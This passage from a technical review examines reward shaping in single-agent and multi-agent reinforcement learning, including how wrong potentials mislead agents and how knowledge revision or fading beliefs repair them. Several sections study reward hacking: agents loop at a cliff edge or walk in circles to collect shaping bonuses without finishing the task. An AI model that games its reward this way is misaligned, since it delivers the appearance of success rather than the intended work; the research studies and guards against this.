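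| | No shaping | Goal potential only | Context-sensitive shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 217.8 | 255.6 | 276.7 |
| Steps per episode | 30.0 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
| Collisions per episode | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Uses of the other agent's position per episode | 6.0 | 7.0 | 2.2 |

Agents with only the goal potential finished soonest, but context-sensitive shaping earned 8% more because it helped agent 2 let agent 1 go first. In the smaller grid, context-sensitive shaping earned only slightly more (14.25 compared with 14.05), and its agents collided more often than those with the goal potential alone (0.16 times per episode compared with 0.07). These are averages over 20 runs without a measure of spread, so the smaller difference in reward may be due to chance.

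The potential for interactions was harmful when agents used it everywhere. De Hauwere and colleagues report that agents with only this potential never reached the goal. Agent 2 received penalties for approaching the goal before it had learned the goal's value, and it learned to stay as far from agent 1 as possible. Advice about giving way helped only agents that already had a reason to go to the goal.

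De Hauwere and colleagues conclude that their method leaves the equilibria unchanged because both potentials have the required form. As with any changing potential, this holds only if the agent subtracts the same value when it leaves a state that it added when it arrived. But they don't give a formula for the step at which an agent switches potentials.

The researchers also applied the method to a simulation of air traffic control, in which three aircraft had to pass a waypoint in a set order. The aircraft learned to coordinate much faster than without shaping, and they used information about one another roughly twice per episode instead of six times. The researchers had derived the potential for interactions from the best solution, so the experiment shows that correct advice about the order helps. But they did not test the individual potential alone, so it is unclear how much of the benefit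 came from switching potentials.

### The cost of a joint plan

Context-sensitive shaping needs less shared information than a full joint plan, but the agents still have to observe one another, and the designer has to know which agent should give way. A joint plan requires a central planner to know every agent's goals and abilities. Devlin points out that the agents may represent different owners who don't want to reveal this information, and that the other agents' computing power goes unused while one agent plans.

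The number of possible joint plans also grows with each added agent. *Tensor-Coord* (2026), which concerns planning for groups of language-model agents, gives the example of robots that choose among seven actions at each of 20 steps. One robot has 7²⁰ possible plans, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, while three robots have about 10⁵⁰ joint plans. Devlin and Kudenko kept planning manageable by using rooms and flags, so the two agents' joint plans had only nine and eight steps.

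Agents can also coordinate without a complete joint plan. Devlin describes general rules, such as always driving on the left, that make conflicts less likely without requiring agents to disclose their goals. Another option is to repair plans after a conflict, which is practical if conflicts are rare but takes too much computation if they happen constantly. Agents could also negotiate roles while they learn, but Bahrpeyma lists guarantees for potentials that include learned roles or communication as an open problem.

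Removing conflicts does not always improve the result enough to justify these drawbacks. *Coordination Matters* (2026) describes a test in which five agents chose among 12 tasks on a small grid, and sometimes several chose the same one. During training, the researchers subtracted 1 from the reward for every agent that lost such a contest. This penalty, which was not potential-based, changed how the agents dealt with conflicts, but it changed the original task reward by less than 0.4% for all three learning methods. In the flag maze, by contrast, dividing the flags in advance made a significant difference because a single lost flag could end an agent's guidance for the rest of the episode.

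## How much does the quality of the potential matter in larger tasks?

A better potential usually helps more, but its quality depends on the task as well as on the designer's knowledge. In simulated football, the same advice harmed a team of two but helped teams of three and four on a pitch of the same size. Among 100 simulated shepherds, the same advice led to 89% of the best possible score when the potential was based on places, and to 4% when it was based on moves.

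### Robot football

In KeepAway, a team of simulated robot footballers, the keepers, tries to keep possession of the ball in a small area while the takers, who have one player fewer, try to win it. Researchers call the game TakeAway when the takers are the ones that learn. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko tested shaping in both games in 2011, and Devlin's thesis gives the results.

In KeepAway, three keepers learned where to move when they did not have the ball, against two takers that followed fixed rules. The keepers' reward was the time they kept the ball, with a penalty of 50 for losing it. The potential was the sum of the distances from the keeper nearest the ball to the other two, because a single taker can't block both passes if the keepers spread out. Over 30 runs, keepers with this potential learned to keep the ball significantly longer than keepers without it (p = 10⁻⁸). When the keepers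 received a different set of measurements of the game, shaping made learning faster, but the evidence for better final play was weak (p = 0.07).

In TakeAway, two takers learned to play against three keepers with fixed rules. Each taker repeatedly chose whether to tackle the keeper with the ball or mark one of the others. The researchers compared three kinds of advice:

- Takers with separation advice had a potential that rose as they spread out.
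- With role advice, one taker earned a bonus for switching from marking to tackling and paid the same amount for switching back. The other taker had the opposite incentives.
- The last team received both kinds of advice at once.

The effect depended on the size of the pitch:

| Pitch | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 m and 30 × 30 m | No significant difference | No significant difference |
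| 40 × 40 m | All shaped teams better | Unshaped team better than all shaped teams |
| 50 × 50 m | All shaped teams much better | No significant difference |

On the small pitches, takers learned so quickly without advice that it helped little. On the 40-metre pitch, all three kinds of advice appeared to help after an hour of training, but the unshaped takers caught up after two hours, and after eight they won the ball significantly sooner than any shaped team (p < 0.005). Devlin attributes this to the shaped takers settling on a different joint policy because the advice poorly matched the other settings at that pitch size.

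Adding players reversed the result for separation advice. On the same 40-metre pitch, three takers with this advice ended up performing significantly better than three without it (p = 3 × 10⁻⁸), and four takers with it did better than every other team of four (p = 0.007).

Role advice did not scale as well. The researchers had designed it for one tackler and one marker. Larger teams had several markers, and each got the same reward for marking any keeper, so the markers kept switching between keepers. With four takers on the 40-metre pitch, role advice still made learning faster, but the takers ended up playing no better than they did without shaping.

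In the team that received both kinds of advice, takers stayed further apart when the separation part had a weight of 3 than when it had a weight of 0.25. A weight of 3 worked best on the 40-metre pitch and 0.25 on the 50-metre pitch, so a designer who had tuned the weight on one pitch would have had to retune it for the other.

### A hundred shepherds

Mannion (2017), in *Knowledge-Based Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared a wider range of advice on a single task. A hundred shepherds share nine pastures in a 3 × 3 grid. Twenty-five start in each of the four pastures next to the middle one, and every shepherd either stays or moves to a neighbouring pasture. A pasture with x shepherds is worth x·e^(−x/4), which peaks at 1.47 when x is 4. Each shepherd's reward is the total value of all nine pastures.

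There are far too many shepherds for the land, so the best solution is to sacrifice one pasture. Sending 68 shepherds there and four to each of the others gives a total of 11.77, compared with only 6.22 when everyone is spread evenly.

Mannion wrote four potentials, each giving 10 to a recommended pasture and 0 to the rest. "Overcrowd One" assigns every shepherd its place in the best solution. "Middle" recommends the middle pasture to everyone, which is right for 68 of them. "Spread" divides the shepherds evenly. "Overcrowd All" is deliberately misleading and recommends any pasture that already has five to seven shepherds.

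Each potential came in two versions. The state-based version scores the pasture where the shepherd is. The action-based version scores the move that leads there, and the shepherd adds this score to its learned estimate whenever it chooses a move. The table shows the average total over the last 1,000 of 10,000 episodes, in 50 runs:

| Advice | State-based | Action-based |
|---|---|---|
| Overcrowd One | 10.25 | 11.73 |
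| Middle | 10.50 | 0.47 |
| Spread | 8.31 | 6.43 |
| Overcrowd All | 6.22 | 5.06 |

Shepherds without shaping reached 7.23, and those that moved at random reached 6.95. Four of the eight versions did worse than no shaping and significantly worse than random movement.

The two results for Middle differ most. In the state-based version, a shepherd earns a bonus when it arrives in the middle and has to repay it when the episode ends, so the attraction fades as the shepherd learns about the repayment. Many shepherds crowded into the middle at first, but some moved elsewhere at random. This raised the total, and the group learned to leave enough shepherds outside. Mannion explains that in the action-based version, the advice directly pushes all 100 shepherds towards the middle.

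When every shepherd is in the middle, the total is almost zero, and any shepherd that goes to an empty pasture instead raises it by 0.78. Each shepherd therefore has a reason to leave, so the group has not settled on a poor equilibrium. It had still not learned to leave the middle after 10,000 episodes.

The near-perfect result for Overcrowd One may have the same cause. Mannion also trained shepherds rewarded only with the value of their own pasture. With the action-based version of Overcrowd One they reached 11.74, although the 68 in the middle pasture earned almost nothing and each could have earned about 1.4 by staying in a neighbouring one. With the state-based version they reached 6.23, about the same as the 6.26 without shaping. Under the action-based version, the shepherds were apparently still following the advice against their own interests at the end of training, because a potential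 of 10 is nearly seven times the most a pasture can yield.

Mannion did not vary the size of the potentials, but cites Grześ and Kudenko (2009), who found that, for single agents, a larger potential can increase both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

### Straight lines and shortest paths

The shepherd potentials are based on quite different ideas, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of one mistake in an otherwise sensible potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar isolated such an effect in 2026 for a single agent by comparing a potential that uses the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, with one that uses the shortest path around them.

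The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. The map changed every episode, and stepping into lava ended the episode without a reward. The agent learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a neural network's policy directly, and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 part of the grid. The study had 160 runs, ten for each combination of task, view and reward, and the researchers registered their main comparisons in advance.

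They scored each run by its average success rate over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential was significantly better than both alternatives with either view, although its advantage over no shaping with the wide view was borderline (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference there. Runs varied so much that even the drop from 0.56 to 0.45 could easily be chance. The straight-line potential was most clearly harmful on the wall task with the narrow view, where it did significantly worse than no shaping (p = 0.002).

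The shortest-path potential helped on the lava task because the agent's main difficulty was finding the gap. With the wide view, 88% of the unshaped agent's timeouts came before it crossed the lava line. Agents with the straight-line potential timed out on the near side in 23% of their final episodes, compared with 6% for agents with the shortest-path potential.

Even the straight-line potential was far better than a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal with no penalty for moving away. In a further 20 runs with that bonus, the agent never learned the task.

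### Why shaping rewarded the step into lava

Shaping also made the agent die more often early on. With the wide view, 23% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, 29% with the shortest-path potential and 53% with the straight-line potential. With the narrow view, the figures were 19%, 43% and 58%.

Part of the cause is that terminal states have zero potential, so when the other potentials are negative, shaping rewards the last step into any terminal state. Halfway to the goal, the potential in this study was −0.5, so a step into lava earned a shaping reward of 0.5. The best step towards the goal earned only about 0.12 with the straight-line potential.

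The discounted shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying never becomes the best policy. But dying brings all the remaining shaping reward at once, which is attractive to an agent that has not yet learned what reward it gives up by dying. The straight-line potential probably caused more deaths because it also drew the agent up to the lava in places where there was no gap.

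Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to reduce early deaths by lowering the straight-line potential of the cells next to the lava, but the early death rate was 56%, compared with 53% without the change. This probably failed because the agent gets the penalty back. If a cell's potential falls by 0.12, the agent loses 0.12 when it enters the cell but gains an extra 0.12 when it steps from there into the lava. The change also penalises the approach to the gap, which lies in the same line.

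### Accurate potentials that did not help

The shortest-path potential scored lowest on the wall task with the narrow view. The agent learned the task well in seven of the ten runs but never learned it in the other three, where it went round in loops until time ran out in almost every episode. Without shaping, the agent learned the task in all ten runs.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the failures came from the small bonus that a negative potential gives for every step, even when the agent stands still. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). To test this explanation, they added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, a kind of shift that Müller and Kudenko proposed in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).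 Standing still then brought a small penalty, but two of ten runs still never learned.

The cause is unknown. One possible cause is that the potential depends on the agent's position on the whole map, which the agent cannot see. The agent therefore receives different shaping rewards in places that look identical to it, and with a smaller view, more places look identical. Another possible cause is the program's automatic rescaling of rewards, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

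Even a potential that equals the true value of every state can fail to produce a reliable gain. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trading game with a known exact solution, so the researchers could use the optimal values as the potential for a broker that learned with PPO. In five pairs of runs, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and it helped in three pairs. Shaping also increased the reward's step-to-step variation by about 75%, which may have hidden some of the information it added.

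### From one agent to a team

The lava and wall results come from a single agent. They would apply to a group only if the shortest path stayed open when other agents used it and finding the way was a bigger problem than coordinating. If ten robots all had the same gap on their shortest route, they could still end up in a traffic jam even with a perfect map. The early deaths would be a temporary setback only if the agents could still learn to work together while some of them kept dropping out.

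The closest test with several learners supports part of the result. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Collaborative Search-and-Capture in Cluttered Environments*, trained three pursuers to catch one evader among obstacles, using a multi-agent version of PPO. They trained the pursuers on a 10 × 10 metre map, where every method caught the evader every time, and then tested them on larger maps they had never seen:

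| Method | 15 × 15 m | 20 × 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with shortest-path guidance | 98% | 54% |
| Learning with straight-line guidance | 84% | 48% |
| Learning without guidance | 60% | 42% |
| Fixed rules with shortest-path planning | 96% | 42% |

Whenever an obstacle blocked the direct route, straight-line guidance led pursuers towards its surface. But the teams differed in more than the potential. Each guided pursuer also saw an arrow that pointed either along the planned path or straight at its target, so some of the difference may come from better information rather than better rewards. The guided teams also had a method for dividing up unexplored areas, which the unguided team lacked, and this may be why even straight-line guidance did so much better than none. On the middle-sized map, fixed rules with the same planner did almost as well as learning, so much of the performance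 there came from the planner.

The guarantee that equilibria stay unchanged does not cover this whole system, because Ying and colleagues also gave pursuers a bonus for moving in the direction of the arrow, and that bonus was not potential-based.

### Shaping advice in deep multi-agent learning

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021) applied potentials over states and actions to actor-critic learning in *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In actor-critic learning, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good the results will be. The critics could use information from all the agents during training, but afterwards each agent had to act on its own observations.

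The researchers used three tasks with rare rewards. In one, several agents had to cover several landmarks without colliding. In another, agents covered landmarks to hide the true target from an adversary. In the third, predators chased a faster prey. For the landmark tasks, the designers assigned each agent its own landmark in advance, and the potential rose as the team's distances to these landmarks fell. The researchers note that without such an assignment, agents might be drawn to different landmarks at different moments.

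Potentials based on distance gave higher average scores in all three tasks when they also penalised actions pointing away from the target. With or without this penalty, they did much better than the original rewards alone. Agents given only the original rewards in the first task didn't learn to cover any of the landmarks.

Action-based advice therefore did best here, although it produced the worst result among the shepherds. The content of the advice may explain the difference. Agents assigned separate landmarks could all follow it at once, as could the shepherds assigned individual places in Overcrowd One. The predators shared a target, but this suited their task because one capture rewarded them all. Xiao and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong advice, such as assigning every agent the same landmark, so their results do not show how well actor-critic learners recover from it.

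Potentials that depend on actions require a correction, and *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an extended version of the work, explains that the effect of this correction depends on the algorithm. In a simple method that learns from the total reward at the end of each episode, the full correction cancels the advice. In actor-critic learning, the advice still influences the agents while the estimates are settling.

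Xiao and colleagues also proved that once training with shaping has settled, no agent can gain much in the original game by adjusting its policy slightly. The limit on this gain shrinks as the critic becomes more accurate. This guarantee is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because a large change of policy might still benefit an agent. The proof does not show that the agents will settle on a good outcome, and it assumes a critic that is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas the experiments used neural networks.

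Some newer systems no longer rely on a designer's fixed guess. *MARS-RA* (2026) scores each cooperating agent's contribution and uses these scores, which change during training, as the potential. It cites the 2015 method of Harutyunyan and colleagues as a safe way to turn any reward into a potential, although Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof for that method in 2020. *MARS-RA*'s shaping formula does not need that conversion because it uses the standard form for potentials that change over time.

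## How can wrong shaping knowledge be detected and revised?

The way agents learn can provide evidence that a potential is wrong, for example if they never complete a planned step. Efthymiadis and colleagues developed two methods that use such evidence to correct a plan or an abstract MDP during training. Both worked well for single agents in simulation. In a group, however, either method could remove correct knowledge just because another agent is in the way.

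### What reward comparisons miss

Comparing the shaped reward with the task's own reward cannot reveal a wrong potential, because the policies rank in the same order under both.

More refined comparisons have the same blind spot. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. They designed it for judging rewards that a program has learned from people. It first converts each reward function R to a standard form:

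C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S') ]

The capital letters S, A and S' stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E for the average over those draws. EPIC then uses the correlation between the two standard forms to compute a distance from 0 to 1. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0.

The three-state path from earlier shows why shaping drops out. The designer had the map backwards and gave A, B and C potentials of 20, 10 and 0, which average 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward for moving from A to B is −11. The average shaping reward for a move to a random state is −11 from A, −1 from B and −1 from a random starting state. The standard form of the shaping reward is therefore

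−11 + 0.9 × (−1) − (−11) − 0.9 × (−1) = 0

The same happens for every move and every potential, so EPIC puts the shaped reward at distance zero from the original.

*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) proposed a family of measures with stronger guarantees, which also remove potential-based shaping before comparing rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) likewise treats rewards that differ only by such shaping as equivalent. This suits the measures' purpose, which is to predict how well a policy trained on one reward would do under another, but it means they can't distinguish a helpful potential from a harmful one.

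Distance measures can still catch programming mistakes. If the designer leaves γ out of the shaping formula on the three-state path, the standard form of the shaping reward becomes 0.1 × (Φ(s') − 10), which is 1 for a move into A and −1 for a move into C. The distance is then normally above zero, so the designer can tell that the guarantee no longer applies.

### Signs during training

A designer can check a plan or an abstract MDP against what happens in training. If the plan includes a flag in room C, the agent should sometimes find a flag there. If the model includes a door between two rooms, the agent should sometimes go through it. A step that never succeeds suggests a false belief, and an unexpected success suggests a missing one, so the designer learns which belief to correct or add.

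A potential such as the negative distance to the goal makes no predictions of this kind, so the designer has to train some agents with it and some without, and compare their task reward. Learning speed is a poor guide, as Devlin and Kudenko's six-state game showed.

The comparison needs many runs unless the damage is severe. In that game, 72% of unshaped pairs reached the best outcome and none of the pairs with the bad potential did. Five shaped runs that all missed the best outcome would be enough to raise suspicion, since five unshaped pairs would all miss it only about 0.2% of the time. But if the potential had lowered the rate to 60%, the designer would need about 240 shaped and 240 unshaped runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

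A wrong potential can also pass this test, as the false one did when Devlin repeated the game with other settings. Doing better than unshaped agents shows only that the potential is better than no shaping.

### Revising a plan

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2013), in *Overcoming Erroneous Domain Knowledge in Plan-Based Reward Shaping*, gave the first account of how an agent could correct its plan while it learned. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, set out the algorithm in full. They used the flag maze with a single agent. When the plan includes a flag that does not exist, the correction has four steps:

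1. **Mark the suspect step.** For each flag in the plan, the program divides the number of episodes in which the agent found it by the number in which it did not. If the ratio falls below 0.3, the program marks the flag for checking. Two successes and ten failures, for example, give a ratio of 0.2.
2. **Search for the flag.** When the agent next enters the room where the flag should be, it stops learning and tries every action in every square. If it runs out of untried actions in a square, or steps out of the room, the program puts it back in a square where some remain. Each action and each jump costs one time step.
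3. **Correct the facts.** If the agent finds the flag, the program resets the ratio and learning resumes. If the search fails, the program deletes the flag from its list of facts.
4. **Make a new plan.** At the end of the episode, the planner computes a plan from the corrected list, and the potential follows the new plan from then on.

In the 2016 paper's example, the maze has one flag, in room A, but the designer's list includes another in room C. The original nine-step plan sends the agent to room C first. The agent earns shaping rewards for entering hall B and room C, then gets stuck because every later step requires the nonexistent flag. Even taking the real flag brings no shaping reward. The corrected plan has four steps: enter room A, take the flag, return to the hall, and go to room D, where the exit is.

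The agent does not need to search for flags that are missing from the plan. If it happens to pick one up, the program adds the flag to the list and makes a new plan.

In the 2013 experiments, agents that could revise their plans matched agents with a correct plan after a few hundred episodes, while agents that could not did worse throughout the 50,000 episodes. The 2016 paper reports the same pattern with one to three nonexistent flags, and similar results with up to eight.

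In Efthymiadis's experiments, when the agent's knowledge included nonexistent flags, it began to revise its plan at around episode 50 and had a correct one by about episode 400. When the knowledge omitted flags, revision took from about episode 100 to episode 600, probably because the agent had to come across each missing flag by chance. Efthymiadis counted 450 cases out of 50,000 in which it never found them all.

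Even without revision, agents with wrong plans did better than agents with no plan. Most of the plan was usually right, so it still helped, unlike the plan with the nonexistent door in Grześ and Kudenko's experiment.

Efthymiadis also tested the method in the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*, where the agent had to learn what order to construct buildings in to produce a powerful warship quickly. Each run lasted 500 games and took 14 to 16 hours. When the plan included two to five units or buildings that the agent could not make, revision again let the agent perform almost as well as one with a correct plan, but the plan was not fully correct until about game 350. Plans that left out buildings were correct by about game 200.

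The method cannot detect steps in the wrong order, because if every flag exists but the plan visits them by a roundabout route, each step still succeeds. It also needs a simulator, because a real robot cannot jump back to an earlier position. The method further assumes that actions always have the same result. Efthymiadis and colleagues point out that if outcomes varied by chance, the agent would keep removing facts and putting them back.

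### Revising an abstract MDP

In 2015, Efthymiadis and colleagues avoided these problems by revising an abstract MDP gradually, without a search. The model gives each transition between abstract states a probability P, which starts at 1 if the designer fully trusts it. After every episode, the program updates each transition:

- P ← P + α(1 − P) if the agent made the transition during the episode
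- P ← P + α(0 − P) if it did not

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of revision. If the agent makes a transition that is not in the model, the program adds it with a probability of 1. It then solves the model again, using

V(z) = max P(z,z') [ R(z,z') + γV(z') ]

where z is an abstract state and the maximum runs over the states z' that might follow it. The new values become the potential for the next episode.

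Suppose the designer wrongly believes that a door leads straight from a hall to the exit, when the agent actually has to go through a kitchen and then a study. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 100, and α is 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9 for the model and 0.99 for the agent. With the model's discount factor, the exit is worth 100 from the study, 90 from the kitchen and 81 from the hall by the real route.

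| Episodes completed | Probability of the door | Value of the hall by the door | Potential of the hall | Shaping reward for hall to kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | −10.9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90 | 90 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 81 | 81 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 35 | 81 | 8.1 |

At first the model penalises the agent for taking the only real route, because in the model the hall is closer to the exit than the kitchen is. After two episodes, the model values the real route at least as highly as the door, and the penalty has become a bonus.

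Efthymiadis and colleagues tested knowledge revision in the flag maze with 30 runs of 50,000 episodes. Including nonexistent flags in the model did no harm even without revision. When the model lacked one to three real flags, revision helped, and agents did about as well as those that revised a plan. Revision helped most when the model combined missing and nonexistent flags with misplaced flags and wrong connections between rooms. In some runs the model contained no correct facts, yet agents with revision ended up performing close to agents with a correct model.

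In the second test, which involved chance, a small drone had to search a building for a villain without being caught. Finding the villain earned a reward of 1,000, while being caught brought a penalty of 50 and ended the episode. A safe route always existed. Off that route, the chance of detection was 40% to 60% in rooms and 70% to 90% in corridors. The model contained two to five errors, such as a missing room, a corridor that did not exist or a detection risk of zero in every corridor.

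On all four building plans, drones with revision quickly came close to the performance of drones with a correct model. Drones that kept the wrong model took about 1,000 episodes to find the best policy on three of the plans, and more than 4,000 episodes to begin improving on the fourth. Drones without shaping did not find a good policy within 3,000 episodes. By episode 15,000, all the drones performed equally well, as the theory for a single agent predicts.

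Solving the abstract model again after every episode can be slow. Efthymiadis reports that some models had more than 100,000 states and took over five minutes to solve, and up to 17. At five minutes per solution, revising after every one of 50,000 episodes would take almost six months. The abstract model's discount factor also needs careful tuning. Efthymiadis tried four values in the flag maze, and 0.9 worked much better than the others. A poor choice could remove most of the benefit of shaping.

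### Correct knowledge that fades

The update lowers the probability of every transition the agent did not make, including those it never tried. If the agent makes a transition in a fraction q of its episodes, the transition's probability P settles around q. P therefore measures how often the agent uses a door rather than how often the door opens.

The table above would look the same if the door to the exit were real and the agent had failed to find it. In that case, the initial penalty of 10.9 for going into the kitchen would rightly discourage a detour, but two episodes later the agent would receive a bonus for taking it. Efthymiadis recognised that the agent could lose correct beliefs in this way, but did not see it happen in the experiments. The agents in those experiments chose 30% of their actions at random, which probably kept most of the real transitions in use.

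The algorithm also does not revise the rewards in the model. If the designer overestimates a room's reward, that error will keep misleading the agent as long as the agent can reach the room.

### Newer methods of detection and repair

More recent work has focused on shaping that language models help produce. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write an extra reward as code, then tested it in a training run of 500 episodes. If the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded in fewer than 20% of episodes, the program warned that the agent might be collecting bonuses without completing the task. If both the average reward and the success rate were below 0.1, it warned that the bonuses might be too weak. The language model could then rewrite the code up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 episodes.

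In one case the model had written a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The cycle of testing and rewriting can repair mistakes like this one, but the average success rates over ten runs varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | No shaping | First version of the code | After revision | Reward designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
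| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a line of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Cross four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the last two tasks, agents trained without any shaping reward had the highest average, so revision had undone only part of the damage. A designer would have needed to train an unshaped agent for comparison to discover this.

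On the first two tasks, more of the improvement came from general advice to the language model than from diagnosing a particular fault. On the corridor task, the success rate was 11.5% when the model was given only the numbers from the test run. It rose to 70.7% when the model was also given a list of common mistakes, and to 86.7% when the program added its specific warnings, though this last increase could be due to chance. Some of the warnings were also false alarms. In a smaller test with three runs, switching off the warning about collected bonuses raised success on this task from 71% to 100%, apparently because the warning had led the model to rewrite code that already worked.

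These extra rewards were not potential-based. With potential-based shaping, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total for every policy, so a high reward with little success would be a much weaker sign of trouble. Undiscounted totals can still mislead, as they did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's wall task.

Müller and Kudenko keep the potential-based form but update the potential. A small vision language model compares pairs of images from the agent's training and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network learns scores that fit these choices, and the scores become the potential. As the agent reaches new situations, the program collects new comparisons and trains the network further.

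They argue that wrong choices by the vision model can slow learning but cannot change the best policy, so a small, cheap model is good enough. However, the program does not check the choices against the agent's success. If the vision model misjudges the same kind of image every time, further comparisons will repeat the mistake. The argument also covers only a single agent. In a group, a temporary error could determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

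### When another agent looks like an error

Suppose two agents in the flag maze can revise their plans, and agent 2 takes flag E in most episodes. Agent 1 rarely finds it, so its ratio falls below 0.3, the search fails and the program deletes the flag from agent 1's plan. This may help the team, since agent 1 now has a plan for the remaining flags. But if agent 2 later changes its route, the agents will collect flag E only if one of them finds it by chance.

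With more agents, the whole team could delete a flag that is always there. If five agents each reach a flag first in one episode out of five, each has a ratio of 1 to 4, or 0.25, which is below the threshold. Each agent will then delete the flag from its plan if it searches the room after another agent has taken the flag.

The original studies of revision involved only one agent, and the 2013 paper left groups of agents for future work. The later two-agent test of abstract MDPs did not show how much revision contributed.

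Revision could turn a good potential into a bad one. In the six-state game, suppose both agents start with an accurate abstract MDP and no discounting. The model gives x2 a potential of 10, because it can lead to the best outcome, and x3 a potential of 9, because it leads to the safe one. If the agents take the safe route once, the model's probability of going from x2 to the best outcome falls to 0.9, and the two potentials are equal. After ten episodes on the safe route, x2 has a potential of only 3.5. The shaping now draws the agents towards the poorer equilibrium, although the game has not changed.

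Neither method would have repaired the false potential in Devlin and Kudenko's version of this game. Its only fault was that it favoured x5, a bad state that the agents can reach, so no step fails.

A more cautious rule would lower a probability only after the agent tries a transition and fails. The potential of x2 would then stay at 10 while the agents took the safe route. But early in training, the agents often fail to match each other in x2, and the rule would count each failure as evidence against the best outcome, even though they failed only because they had not yet learned to coordinate.

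## Can a learner discount shaping that it cannot repair?

A single learner can recover from false shaping without identifying the mistake, as long as the shaping's influence fades and the learner keeps exploring. Researchers have reduced that influence according to the learner's experience, a schedule or the measured task reward. None of these methods guarantees that a group of learners will leave a poor equilibrium once false shaping has led them there.

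### Beliefs that fade with experience

Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the designer's advice as a belief about the task's own reward. The agent receives a mixture of the reward the designer expected and the reward the environment has actually given, and each observation shifts the mixture towards the environment. If a step always earns μ and the designer expected μ0, the agent receives

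(m × μ0 + n × μ) / (m + n)

where n is the number of observations so far. The number m expresses the designer's confidence, as if the designer had already made m observations of μ0.

Suppose every step really costs 1, so μ = −1. The table shows what the agent receives under a modest belief and under a strong one:

| Observations (n) | μ0 = 1, m = 1,000 | μ0 = 100, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
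| 1,000 | 0 | 90.8 |
| 9,000 | −0.8 | 52.2 |
| 100,000 | −0.98 | 8.2 |

The modest belief stops producing a bonus after 1,000 observations, and the strong one after a million. In both cases the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n but never reaches zero.

Marom and Rosman proved that Q-learning with these rewards still finds the best policy under its usual conditions. The proof also requires that the designer considered the true reward possible, and that the rewards for a given step always come from the same distribution. Similar steps can share one belief only if they have the same true reward. A belief about "every step towards the exit" would break this rule if the last step earned an extra reward.

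The method was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to jump over a cliff. The jump succeeded 20% of the time, and a failure sent the agent back to the start. Q-learning without advice needed about 700 episodes to reach the best policy. With the best settings, beliefs that favoured approaching the edge, jumping and heading for the exit led to that policy almost at once, while potential-based shaping took about 50 episodes.

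With the strong belief from the table, however, the agent learned the best policy quickly but lost it around episode 500. It began stepping in and out of the square at the cliff edge to collect the bonus. Steps away from the edge initially carried an equal penalty, but the bonus and the penalty each faded with its own count, so they did not have to cancel as they would with a potential. Since the test lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 100 steps, the bonus was still above 8 at the end. According to the proof, the agent would eventually recover, but not within this test.

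When the advice was incomplete, covering only the approach to the edge, the agent again walked in and out of that square and did worse than without advice. Bahrpeyma warns more generally that a false belief may not fade quickly enough for a particular learning problem.

In a second test, on backgammon, fading out crude advice was clearly better than leaving it in place. Marom and Rosman wrote beginner's rules, such as avoiding exposed pieces, that are often wrong in strong play. They trained neural networks for 50,000 games and played them against a network trained for as long without advice. With the more detailed set of rules, the network whose advice faded won 60% of the points by the end. A network that received the same advice as a constant reward never reached 50%.

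### Advice that ends on a set date

After finding the error in the proof for learned advice, Behboudian and colleagues proposed keeping advice out of the reward altogether. Their agent learns its action values Q from the task reward alone. A second table, A, estimates how much approval from the adviser each action will bring in the long run. The agent then picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + ξA(s,a)

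The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no direct influence after C episodes.

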